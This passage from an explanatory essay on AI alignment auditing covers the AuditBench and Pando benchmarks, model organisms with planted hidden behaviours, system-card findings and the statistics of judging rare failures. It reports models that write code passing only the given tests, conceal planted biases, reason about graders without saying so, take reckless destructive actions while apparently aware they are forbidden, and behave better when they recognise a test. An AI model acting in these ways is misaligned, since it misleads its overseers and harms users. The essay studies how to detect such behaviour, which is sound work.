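In the other case, a sparse autoencoder helped the investigator find the model's bias, a scepticism about AI regulation that it expresses when a conversation turns to specific legislation. In the version that learned the bias from documents and was trained to hide it by supervised fine-tuning, the investigator found it in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the autoencoder. The active features were labelled as relating to AI governance and regulation, so the investigator asked about AI policy until the bias showed. The investigator succeeded more often with activation oracles, in 14 of 16 runs, but scaffolded prefilling and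 scaffolded text completion each led to 15 successes.

The regulation case is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Sheshadri and colleagues adjusted their tools' settings on 12 of the 56 models, including the one in this case. They did not use Contextual Optimism when adjusting the settings.

### Evidence that the investigator did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator, by checking whether each tool's output contained good evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test failed to help the investigator. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three reasons for it.

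The investigator often neglected its tools, and it never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. With the plain version, it succeeded only about 15 per cent of the time on the document-trained behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably revealed. Both versions have the same access to the model, so much of the scaffolded tools' lead seems to come from persistence.

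Some tools misled the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have. After reading Petri's summaries, the investigator questioned the target about a third as often as usual, and half of these runs tested ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Petri helped the investigator find the habit of deferring to mistaken users, which it identified in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. But it found concern about animal welfare in only 37 runs with Petri, compared with 60 using chat alone.

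Sometimes the investigator saw good evidence and misread it. For one model, which writes code that passes only the tests it has been given, the autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. It also misread black-box evidence. Petri's summaries of another model described its enthusiasm growing through the conversation, but the investigator called this sycophancy.

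AuditBench's scores therefore measure how well a particular investigator does with a tool. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable investigators may narrow the gap. For now, the difference between 58.0 and 35.5 per cent is good evidence about which tools to give an automated auditor, but much weaker evidence about how much information a network's internals contain.

### Pando and the elicitation confounder

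AuditBench also doesn't show why an internal tool helps when it does. The tool may reveal something that the outputs don't, or it may suggest a question that the investigator could have asked without it. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the elicitation confounder. An internal tool can look useful when the gain comes from getting the model to reveal more through its outputs.

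To control for this, they trained 720 versions of the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. The decisions are whether to buy a car, choose a film or violate a safety policy. Each case has ten named fields, and each rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of them. For example, a two-field rule might be to buy a car with more than 200 horsepower only if it is red, and a less powerful car only if it is blue.

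The models also differ in how they explain themselves:

- Models with faithful explanations learned to name the fields that decide the case, here horsepower and colour.
- Models with misleading explanations learned to give a different rule, with no fields in common with the real one, such as brand and year.
- Models with no explanation learned only to answer "yes" or "no".

The investigator receives ten random cases with the tested model's answers, and at most one other source of information. This can be the output of an internal tool on the same ten cases, or the tested model's own explanation. A program obtains the explanation by starting the tested model's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because". One language model works out a rule from this information, and a second applies the rule to 90 further cases. The score is the percentage of the tested model's answers that the second model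 predicts correctly.

### How much internal access could add

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what an internal tool can contribute. Let *D* be the ten cases with their answers, *V* the model's explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new case and *Y* the model's answer to it. Then:

gain in accuracy from *W* ≤ √( ½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*) )

The gain is how much better the best possible predictor does with *W* than without it. The conditional mutual information *I* measures how much information *W* adds about *Y* once *D*, *V* and *X* are known. Its unit here is the nat, and a yes-or-no answer contains at most 0.69 nats. If the tool only repeats what the cases and the explanation already reveal, both *I* and the gain are zero.

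If *I* is 0.02 nats, the limit is √0.01 = 0.1, so the tool can add at most 10 percentage points. Suppose that without the tool the best predictor can do no better than a coin toss, and that the tool's output always shifts the odds to 60 to 40, towards "yes" in half the cases and towards "no" in the other half. This shift takes 0.693 − 0.673 = 0.020 nats and raises accuracy from 50 to 60 per cent, so the limit is almost exact in this case. The limit is useless when *I* is large. At 0.69 nats it allows a gain of 59 points, but a predictor that starts at 50 per cent can gain at most 50.

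In the formula, a better self-explanation *V* leaves less for *W* to add. A study that omits *V* from the comparison may therefore credit the tool with information the model would have given if asked.

### What helped on Pando

These are the average percentages of correct predictions:

| Extra information | No explanation | Faithful explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
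| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about two points. When the explanations were faithful, the model itself was the best source. When they were absent or misleading, the two gradient-based methods raised accuracy by roughly 3 to 5 points compared with the ten cases alone, and RelP did best. The other internal tools gave no reliable benefit, including circuit tracing, which maps how features inside the network affect one another.

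The column for faithful explanations shows how the confounder works. Comparing RelP only with the ten cases shows a gain of 6.4 points, which a reader might credit to internal access. But asking these models to explain themselves, which requires no internal access, produces a larger gain of 8.8 points.

The gradient method measures how much a small change in each field would shift the balance between "yes" and "no". RelP computes a similar relevance score by a different rule. Both therefore measure which fields affect the decision. To check this, Zhong and colleagues measured what made the tools' scores for fields in 80 car-buying models vary. Whether a field belonged to the hidden rule accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in RelP's scores and 19 per cent in the gradient method's. It accounted for only about 2 per cent in the logit lens's scores, while 47 per cent depended on which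 field was being scored. The logit lens showed, for example, that the model was processing a colour, but not whether the colour affected the decision.

RelP's lead grew to about 10 points for models with absent or misleading explanations when the investigator had three cases instead of ten. RelP helped more with finding the right fields than with predicting answers. On rules with four fields, every method scored between 57 and 61 per cent, because an investigator who knows the fields still has to work out the thresholds.

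As a baseline, Zhong and colleagues wrote a program with no internal access and no language model. It searches for decision trees that fit the ten cases and takes a majority vote. It scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 per cent in the three columns, about the same as gradients, and with misleading explanations it nearly matched RelP. The program had a big advantage because it was built for rules that are trees, as this one was. Even so, its score shows that the language model did not get everything it could from the ten cases. Some of the gain from RelP may therefore come from helping an imperfect investigator. The formula doesn't limit that kind of help, because it concerns the best possible predictors.

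### The training of the model organism

Both benchmarks rest on the assumption that a tool that works on a planted behaviour will also work on one that arose by accident. Whether it does depends partly on what else the planting did to the model. For example, the error in AuditBench's KTO data taught models to write the user's next message after their own reply. Sheshadri and colleagues found this in 20.3 per cent of the transcripts they sampled, almost all from models trained with KTO to hide their planted behaviour. They discovered it only because they searched for behaviours they had not planted.

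Wang and colleagues tested whether such damage affects the comparison between tools. They took 80 of the Pando models that give no explanation and retrained each with the same hidden rule. Zhong and colleagues had trained the originals to imitate the right answers, while the new versions learned from pairs of better and worse answers, a method called DPO. The originals had kept 85.7 per cent of the base model's score for chat quality, and their written reasoning was easy to tell from the base model's, but retraining repaired much of this damage.

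Wang and colleagues then ran nine interpretability tools on both versions. The logit lens improved more at revealing a model's rule when the model had regained more of its general knowledge and chat quality. Changes in the validation scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation in that improvement. The logit lens's poor result on Pando may therefore be partly due to the models' loss of general knowledge and chat quality.

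Among 19 of the small models with harmless quirks from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the logit lens again did better on those that had stayed closer to their base model. Its performance had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the models' general knowledge, 0.61 with their chat quality and 0.58 with how natural their written reasoning looked.

Damage does not always make internal tools look worse, as Wang and colleagues' own suite shows, which makes it harder to correct for. They trained 163 medical models with one of three biases: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, treating young patients aggressively, or giving Asian patients low doses. They then used a relative of the logit lens to translate the models' internal activity into words, and counted how many of the words related to the bias. For racial bias, the count was higher in models with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49),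 but for gender bias it was lower in models with better chat quality (−0.40).

How much internal tools helped also depended on the bias. All three tools helped the auditor find the racial bias, but steering made the auditor worse at finding the age bias. Black-box auditing succeeded mostly on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias, with a correlation of 0.79. This is another form of the elicitation confounder, because when the bias already appears in the written reasoning, an auditor has little left to learn from an internal tool.

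Wang and colleagues say that all these relationships are correlational, so they have not shown that restoring a model's chat quality makes its internals easier to read. Their results are still a good reason to distrust a ranking of tools based on a single training method. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow training may leave unusually clear traces inside a network, which would make planted behaviours easier to find than natural ones. If so, the internal tools did poorly even though they were tested on easier targets.

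### The case for each kind of method

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that people should study AI agents as scientists study animals and humans, by observing what they do and changing their surroundings. In one of their examples, two agents each fix a bug, and both fixes pass every test. One agent has written a general solution, while the other has written special cases that satisfy only those tests. Their success rates are the same, but behavioural tests can tell them apart, either by examining the edits each agent made or by running the code on new inputs.

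The argument is strongest for claims about what a system does. "The chatbot confirms more false statements when customers claim expertise" is a claim about outputs, and findings about features could not establish it without evidence from those outputs. Cherep and colleagues accept that internal analysis can support strong claims about causes within a system, but they doubt that such findings translate easily into descriptions of behaviour that hold across different environments. The results of AuditBench and Pando mostly support that doubt.

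A behavioural test can separate two systems only if they behave differently during the test. If a model misbehaves in one conversation out of 100,000, a tester who runs 10,000 random conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing the misbehaviour. A model may also behave well because it recognises the test, in which case more tests of the same kind will give the same misleading result. In both cases, the network may already contain the relevant representation, and an internal tool could find it before the behaviour appears.

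This is a good reason to develop internal tools, but the benchmarks provide little evidence on whether today's tools can do it. AuditBench's models show their behaviours whenever the right situation arises, and none was designed to behave well when it recognises an audit. The internal tools did not help on Contextual Optimism, which comes closest to a behaviour with a rare trigger.

### Both kinds of evidence in system cards

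Companies use both kinds of method on their own models. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a published report on the model's abilities and risks, includes a wide-ranging assessment of alignment, or whether the model acts as its makers intend. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of that assessment, reports that the model sometimes reasoned internally about how a grader would score its work without mentioning this in its written reasoning. Internal methods also regularly detected representations of rule-breaking and concealment during forbidden actions, even when the written reasoning showed no sign of them.

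*White-Box Interpretability*, another page of the summary, describes how Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the network, then used gradients to identify which features mattered causally. The labels on these features included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5, a model released in June, reports, based on behavioural tests, that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals. According to the card, internal analyses indicate that the model is "aware that these actions are transgressive" while it takes them.

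Internal evidence can help distinguish between different causes of the same behaviour. A model might delete a customer's files because it doesn't recognise that this is forbidden, or it might recognise this and delete them anyway. Clearer instructions would help only in the first case. Asking the model afterwards whether the deletion was allowed would test its knowledge, but not whether that knowledge was active when it deleted the files.

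Still, "aware" is a strong word for this evidence. A feature labelled "avoiding suspicion" may also be active when a model reads about suspicion or decides against a suspicious act, and labels can be wrong in the ways the "stop" feature illustrated. Gradients also only estimate a feature's effect, whereas switching the feature off would test it directly.

Some critics think the cards are too confident in other respects. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of the card for an earlier 2026 model, argues that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down. It adds that the evaluators come largely from the same model family as the target, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Internal analysis could help with the first problem, but it would not solve the second if models from that family also label the features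 it finds.

In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. The revision was therefore a response to observed behaviour, whatever internal analyses had contributed to the earlier estimate.

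### How the two kinds of method divide the work

AuditBench and Pando score every tool by whether it helps an investigator describe or predict outputs. An internal tool that showed exactly how a Pando model compares horsepower with its threshold would get no credit unless the investigator also predicted more answers. The low scores are therefore evidence that the tools give auditors little help, but they don't measure how well the tools describe a network's computation.

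Most investigations start with behaviour because that is what needs explaining. The bank's auditor had no reason to look for a feature connected with expertise, among thousands of others, until she knew that claims of expertise made the chatbot fail more often.

Several causes inside the network could produce the same failures in her matched pairs. The chatbot may fail to detect that an accountant's statement is false, it may detect the error but give more weight to the accountant's authority, or it may detect the error but avoid contradicting him. If a feature for false statements is active during the failed replies, the first cause becomes less likely.

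To test the remaining candidates, she has to go back to the outputs. If switching off the feature for expertise doesn't reduce the failures on new messages, she should drop deference to authority as a candidate, however convincing the feature's label is.

Black-box tools can also suggest causes, and in AuditBench they did so more often than internal tools. But these causes are conditions in the input, such as a user who works at Anthropic, whereas internal tools can suggest steps between the input and the reply. An auditor with limited resources should therefore start with varied prompts and matched pairs. Internal tools become worth adding when several possible causes would produce the same replies, or when she suspects that the model recognises her tests.

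## What counts as good evidence for an explanation

The auditor's hypothesis is that the bank's chatbot confirms false statements because it defers to customers who claim expertise. Whether she has enough evidence for it depends on what the bank wants from an explanation. People apply at least four standards:

- Plausibility: the explanation seems sensible to a person.
- Fidelity: the explanation matches what the model does.
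- Prediction: someone who has the explanation can predict the model's outputs on new inputs.
- Control: someone who has the explanation can change the model's behaviour as intended.

Hoffmann and colleagues' bird networks, which relied partly on compression marks, gave plausible explanations that lacked fidelity.

Markus and colleagues divide fidelity into soundness (the explanation is true of the model) and completeness (it contains enough information to work out the output for a given input). If the bank shows the applicant a refused file that the model represents as close to hers, the explanation is sound but far from complete, because nobody could work out the next decision from one file. In 2020, Markus and colleagues found that example-based explanations still lacked quantitative measures. Studies with people fill part of that gap.

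A person can predict outputs well from a wrong explanation. Suppose the bank's model uses only debts, and most applicants with large debts also have low credit scores. Someone who thinks the model uses credit scores will predict most decisions correctly but will be wrong about applicants with low scores and no debts. Held-out prediction, the test that Pando uses, exposes this mistake only if the new cases include such applicants.

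Even a faithful explanation that predicts well may not help people control the model. If the bank learns that its model favors pet owners, it can retrain the model without that field, but the new model may rely on something correlated with owning pets, such as a rural postcode, and approve the same people as before. An explanation can also help with control even when it predicts poorly. In the study on rewriting influential training examples, influence scores identified examples worth editing but poorly predicted the effect of deleting them.

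### Judging the picture or judging the network

Many experiments with people test whether an explanation helps them notice a model's mistakes. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested this with 320 lay people and 11 machine-learning researchers. Each participant saw a photograph, an image network's label for it and the network's confidence score, and decided whether the label was right. Most also saw one kind of explanation. About half the lay people judged pictures from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, many of them everyday objects. The others judged pictures of 120 dog breeds.

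The table gives the lay people's average accuracy in per cent:

| Explanation | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Heatmap from gradients (GradCAM) | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Heatmap from covering parts of the picture | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Heatmap of the most eye-catching object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1 | 57.2 |

The neighbours were training pictures with the predicted label, chosen by their distance from the photograph inside the network. On ImageNet, they raised participants' accuracy by 3.6 points compared with no explanation. Every participant saw a definition of the label and three sample pictures before each question, so the neighbours must have helped because they resembled the photograph. For example, when an animal was half hidden, they showed it close up.

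Neighbours lowered people's accuracy on dog pictures by 4.5 points. Most of the drop came from adversarial pictures, which made up a third of the test. The wrong label was often a breed almost identical to the right one, so the neighbours looked convincing to people who could not tell the two apart. On unaltered dog pictures, weighted by how often each kind occurs in practice, people with neighbours were right 82.9 per cent of the time, more than any other group.

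The accuracy figures are also less impressive than they look. The network had mislabelled two thirds of the test pictures, so a participant who always answered "wrong" would have been right about 67 per cent of the time, and no group reached that accuracy on dogs.

It is hard to tell whether any of these people understood the network better. Someone who recognises a bee-eater can reject the label "lorikeet" without knowing why the network chose it. The heatmap of the most eye-catching object helped about as much as GradCAM, even though a separate program produced it without using the network. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their task measures both how well people classify pictures and how well they judge the network. The neighbours probably helped people mainly to classify the pictures.

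In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) showed 98 English speakers handwritten digits in Kannada, an unfamiliar script used in southern India. Each digit came with a network's classification and three training examples of the predicted digit. The network had misclassified half of the 36 test digits. One group saw ordinary nearest neighbours, while the other saw examples chosen to be typical of the predicted digit, especially in the parts of the image that most influenced the network's classification.

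People shown typical examples judged the classification correctly 70 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those shown nearest neighbours. They were also faster, taking 12.9 seconds per digit instead of 15.7. But they rated the examples no more helpful and their trust in the system no higher, so a survey of opinions would not have shown the improvement.

The typical examples were farther from the digit in question than its nearest neighbours were, with average distances of 6.87 and 4.92. That makes sense if people used them to learn what the digit should look like and then noticed that this one looked different, which is a good way to catch a mistake. But if the bank's staff want to know which old files the model treats like the applicant's, the nearest neighbours are better evidence. Ford and Keane's experiment had no group without examples, so it compares two ways of choosing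 examples and doesn't measure the benefit of having any.

Explanations often don't help people notice an AI's errors. In a user study in *EPIC* (2025), people who saw prototypes were confident in a network's correct predictions but had trouble spotting the incorrect ones. In the experiment in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people gave their own answer before seeing an AI's suggestion. Those with no experience of AI who saw text explanations switched to the AI's answer in 76.7 per cent of cases where the AI was right and they were wrong, and in 73.3 per cent of cases where the AI was wrong and they were right. The explanations were plausible whether or not the AI's answer was correct. People with experience of AI were more discriminating, switching in 51.1 and 36.9 per cent of these cases respectively.

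### Predicting what the model will do

Researchers can test whether people understand a model by asking them to predict its outputs, including its mistakes. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) collected 2,166 such predictions from 32 students, using two models. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each model was wrong on half the test cases, so a student who always gave the true answer would have scored only 50 per cent.

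In one task, the students studied 16 cases with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs on new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations and predicted again. In the other task, they saw a case with the model's output and predicted its output on an altered version of the case, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

One of the five kinds of explanation showed the prototype most similar to the case. Prototypes raised accuracy on altered cases by 9.5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of about 1 to 18 points. On new cases they lowered it by 2.6 points, which could easily be due to chance. Average accuracy without explanations was 63.1 per cent on altered cases and 69.7 per cent on new ones.

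A film review from the experiment shows how a prototype can help. The original said that the film "pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", and the model had called it positive. The altered version replaced "sucks" with "bothers". The prototype was another grudging review with a "but" in the middle, and the program marked "but" and "funny" as the words that made the two reviews similar. Both words remained after the change, which suggested that the model would still call the review positive, and it did. Students who saw this prototype or a list of important words gave five right answers out of six, compared with three out of six without explanations.

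This is better evidence that examples can help people judge a model, because knowing the true answer gave the students no advantage. It is still weak, though. Hase and Bansal report 20 such comparisons, counting each explanation method on each kind of data and each task separately, and only two were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20 even if no method worked. Apart from this result, the only significant one was for LIME, a method that lists the most important fields or words, on the income records.

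The students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. Prototypes got the lowest average rating of the five methods on the income records. Overall, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more accurate predictions.

A similar gap appears when language models explain themselves in words. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports an experiment in which 28 volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one. They were right 61.4 per cent of the time without GPT-4's explanation and 63.4 per cent with it, a difference of about 14 correct predictions in 700. If the predictions are treated as independent, the standard error of that difference is 2.6 points, so the explanations may not have helped at all. With the explanations, the volunteers' average confidence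 rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Inaccurate explanations might cause such results. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by controlling how accurate the explanations were. The researchers showed 200 people wavy lines that a supposed AI sorted into two classes, depending on whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. A heatmap highlighted that stretch, but for three of the four groups, the researchers shifted the highlighting so that it only partly covered the right place. After 20 practice lines with feedback, people predicted the class of 20 more without it.

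| Share of the highlighting in the right place | Accuracy (per cent) | People who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5 | 2 of 48 |

Fidelity mattered, but it was not enough. Even with perfect highlighting, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 lines correctly, and many of the rest did little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. At 55 per cent fidelity, almost nobody could predict the AI's decisions, yet 37 per cent of people still agreed that they understood how it worked.

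Of the 23 participants who predicted accurately, 12 could name the rule, nine named a wrong one, and two reported no pattern. Baer and colleagues suggest that some may have learned to use the heatmap without understanding the rule, or understood it but been unable to put it into words. So an applicant to the bank who correctly predicts her neighbour's refusal may still be wrong about the reason.

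The explanations were heatmaps with no real AI behind them, so the exact figures may not carry over to explanations that use examples. None of these experiments asked people to repair or change a model, so they provide no direct evidence about control.

### Language models in place of people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly have language models make the predictions. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that these models can score well without using the explanation. In their tests, a language model read explanations of a text classifier and then predicted the classifier's outputs on new texts. The classifier was right on half of the texts.

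They also ran the test giving the language model only a description of the task and the names of the classes, with no information about the classifier. The language model still predicted more than 70 per cent of the classifier's outputs on several data sets. Giving the true answer every time would have scored 50 per cent, so the language model must have made at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because the same texts were difficult for both.

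Adding explanations changed little. On texts about dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described "dentist" with words such as "teeth", and another listed "professor" and "faculty" as signs against "dentist". The two methods got the same average score.

Hiding the class names doesn't solve the problem. If the classes are renamed "Class 0" and "Class 1", the language model can no longer answer directly, but an explanation can reveal which class is which. Poché and colleagues showed this with an explanation that only linked "Class 0" to "surgeon". It beat every real method, although it contained nothing about how the classifier decides. They recommend including such an explanation as a baseline, testing on more of the classifier's mistakes and using more than one language model.

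Hong and Roth also ran their experiment with language models as predictors. Explanations raised people's accuracy by two points, a weaker model's by about 30 and a stronger model's by about 15. The comparison is rough because the language models could decline to guess and also judged explanations from other models. But when people and the language model were asked to predict the same answers, their predictions matched only about 60 per cent of the time. An explanation that helps a language model may therefore do little to help the applicant.

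### A search that finds nothing

Suppose the bank repairs its chatbot, and the auditor sends it 1,000 new messages and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance is 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) = 0.003

The failure rate could therefore be as high as 0.3 per cent, or about 3,000 failures in a million conversations. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so she would need about three million trials without a failure to bring it down to one in a million.

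Repeating messages weakens the result. If the auditor sent 20 messages 50 times each, she has 1,000 trials but only 20 different messages. When failure depends mostly on the message, the calculation should use a sample size of 20, and the upper bound becomes 14 per cent of messages.

The calculation also assumes that her messages are a random sample of what customers write. Suppose 1 per cent of real messages are in Spanish, none of hers are, and the chatbot fails on 40 per cent of Spanish messages. The overall failure rate is then at least 0.4 per cent, which is above her upper bound, and testing more English messages would not reveal the Spanish failures.

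The reasoning also fails for an adaptive search, in which each message depends on the replies to earlier ones, because the messages are neither independent nor typical of customers. A good search concentrates on places where failure is likely, so finding no failures may be stronger evidence than 1,000 random trials without a failure. How much stronger depends on how often the search finds a failure when one exists.

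Model organisms make it possible to estimate that. The best tool in AuditBench led the investigator to the planted behaviour in 58 per cent of runs. Suppose the auditor's search is equally good and never raises a false alarm, and that before searching she thought there was a 20 per cent chance of a hidden bias. After a search that finds nothing, the chance is:

(0.20 × 0.42) / (0.20 × 0.42 + 0.80) = 0.095

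A failed search should therefore reduce her estimate from 20 to 9.5 per cent. If the search succeeded 90 per cent of the time, the estimate would fall to 2.4 per cent. Both figures depend on the assumption that a natural bias is as easy to find as a planted one.

Methods for forecasting rare behaviour use more information than a count of failures. A tester with access to a language model's output probabilities can calculate how likely the model is to give a particular harmful reply to a message, even if that reply never appears in the test. She can then track how the highest probability grows as she tries more messages.

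| Number of messages | Highest probability of the harmful reply |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 million |
| 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

In this invented example, each tenfold increase in the number of messages raises the highest probability tenfold. If that continues, the worst of a million messages would have a 1 in 100 chance of producing the reply. Counting failures among the 1,000 test messages would not have revealed this trend, because there would almost certainly have been none.

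The forecast depends on the pattern continuing far beyond the data and on future messages coming from the same source as the test messages. It would miss a failure that happens only when a customer types a secret password, because no message in the sample comes close to triggering it. It is also hard to extend to harm that a model can express in countless ways, since the tester would have to add up the probabilities of all the harmful replies.

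### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Suppose the model that judges the chatbot's replies flags 5 per cent of them as failures. It catches 80 per cent of real failures (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 3 per cent of good replies (its false-alarm rate). If *t* is the true failure rate, then:

0.05 = 0.80*t* + 0.03(1 − *t*), so *t* = (0.05 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03) = 0.026

The true rate is about 2.6 per cent, roughly half of what the judge reported. Out of 10,000 replies, about 260 would be failures. The judge would flag 208 of them, along with 292 good replies, so more than half of its 500 flags would be false alarms. An auditor who looks for what the flagged replies have in common may end up explaining the judge's mistakes.

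The correction is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 1 per cent, the true failure rate would be 5.1 per cent, but if it were 5 per cent, the true failure rate would be zero. The auditor can estimate the false-alarm rate by checking a sample by hand. But if the judge wrongly flagged 6 of 200 good replies, the 95 per cent interval for the false-alarm rate would run from about 1 to 6 per cent, so the chatbot's true failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about 5 per cent.

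A test that finds no failures is also weaker evidence if the judge misses some. If the judge catches only 80 per cent of failures and flags none of 1,000 replies, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3 to 0.37 per cent.

Judges can make two equally safe models look different. Suppose another bank's chatbot also fails 2.6 per cent of the time, but writes its good replies in a style that the judge wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the time. The measured failure rate would then be about 3.1 per cent for that chatbot and 5 per cent for the first.

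Red teams face a related problem when they compare attack success rates, the percentages of attacks that bring out the unwanted behaviour. Chouldechova and colleagues treat it as a question of validity, or whether a number measures what people take it to measure. Suppose one team sends each harmful request once, while another sends it 50 times and counts a success if any attempt works. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the first team would report 1 per cent and the second would report 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5 per cent, for the same model.

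Neither figure is wrong, because the lower one describes a person who tries once and the higher one describes a persistent attacker. The teams may also disagree about which requests are harmful or how complete a harmful answer has to be. Correcting for the judge's errors cannot fix this, because the correction works only if the teams agree on what counts as a failure. Showing that one model is safer than another requires rates measured on the same requests, with the same number of attempts, the same definition of failure and judges whose errors are known for both models.

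### Models that recognise a test

Even a large, representative set of messages with a perfect judge can mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of the conversations it treats as real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90 per cent of the auditor's messages as tests, it will misbehave in 0.1 per cent of them. She then has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 trials, in which case she would report an upper bound of 3,000 failures in a million conversations. If the model treats every customer conversation as real, the true number is 10,000.

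With a million trials of the same kind, she would estimate the failure rate very precisely at 0.1 per cent, which is a tenth of the rate in actual use.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested gives only a minimum for how often it recognises a test, because it can recognise one without mentioning it. The auditor can instead vary how realistic the test is while keeping the opportunity to misbehave the same. If the model misbehaves more as the tests become more realistic, the earlier results were too favourable. No change is mildly reassuring, as it was in the coding audits that used material from real deployments, but the model might still recognise every version as a test.

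With white-box access, an investigator can look for a feature that is active during tests but not during ordinary use, switch it off and rerun the tests. If misbehaviour increases, and switching off unrelated features has no such effect, the model had probably been behaving better because it detected the test. Records of actual use also help with this, because they contain conversations that nobody set up as tests, but they are poor evidence about situations that have not come up yet.

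Adding methods that examine a model's internals to behavioural tests does not remove the risk of deception. *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* reports trials in which models misled both kinds of audit.

### Minimum evidence for four kinds of claim

How much evidence the auditor needs depends on what she wants to claim. The table lists the minimum evidence needed to support each kind of claim about the bank's systems, along with weaker evidence that people often mistake for sufficient.

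| Claim | Minimum evidence | Not enough by itself |
|---|---|---|
| This case is typical of what the model does | The model's outputs on a random sample of real cases from the same group, with a margin of error | A prototype, or a few similar cases |
| Certain training data caused the behaviour | Several models retrained without those data and any near-duplicates, compared with models retrained without an equal number of similar examples | A high influence score, or a training example that resembles the output |
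| A feature of the input caused the behaviour | New matched pairs that differ only in that feature, compared with how often the output changes when the input stays the same | A feature that many known failures share |
| The behaviour is absent, or rarer than a stated rate | Enough independent trials that represent the intended use, a judge with known error rates, and checks for test recognition; for an adaptive search, also its success rate on planted behaviours | A red team that found nothing |

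## What philosophers count as an explanation

People disagree about what an explanation is, so someone can accept all of an auditor's evidence and still deny that she has explained anything. The modern debate among philosophers of science began in the 1940s, and their accounts differ on whether audits, prototypes and training examples count as explanations.

The AuditBench model that flatters Anthropic's staff is a good case to try them on. An investigator found that it praises people's work excessively only when they seem to work at Anthropic. Suppose a user mentions that he works there and submits a research plan with an obvious flaw, and the model calls the plan brilliant. He asks why, and gets three answers:

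- An auditor tells him about the regularity, which she has tested on new matched pairs of messages.
- A designer shows him a prototype, a typical conversation in which the model gushes over a plan from someone at Anthropic.
- An engineer shows him an influential training example, one of the 3,000 conversations from which this version of the model learned the habit.

### Deducing the reply from a law

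Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, held that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and the conditions in which it happened. The auditor can put her answer in this form:

1. Law: whenever someone who seems to work at Anthropic asks for feedback, the model praises the work excessively.
2. Condition: this user said that he works at Anthropic and asked for feedback on his plan.
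3. Conclusion: the model praised his plan excessively.

Hempel and Oppenheim require that an explanation's conclusion follow logically from its premises, and that the premises include a general law that the deduction needs, be testable in principle, and be true. The auditor's answer meets all four requirements if her regularity has no exceptions and counts as a law.

A law has to be more than a coincidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compare the statement that all gases expand when heated at constant pressure with the statement that everyone on a certain school board in 1964 was bald. Both might be true, but joining the board would not have made anyone bald. A pattern that an auditor notices in twenty old transcripts may likewise be a coincidence. If it also holds on new messages that she wrote to break it, it is more like the gas law, although it covers only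 one version of one model.

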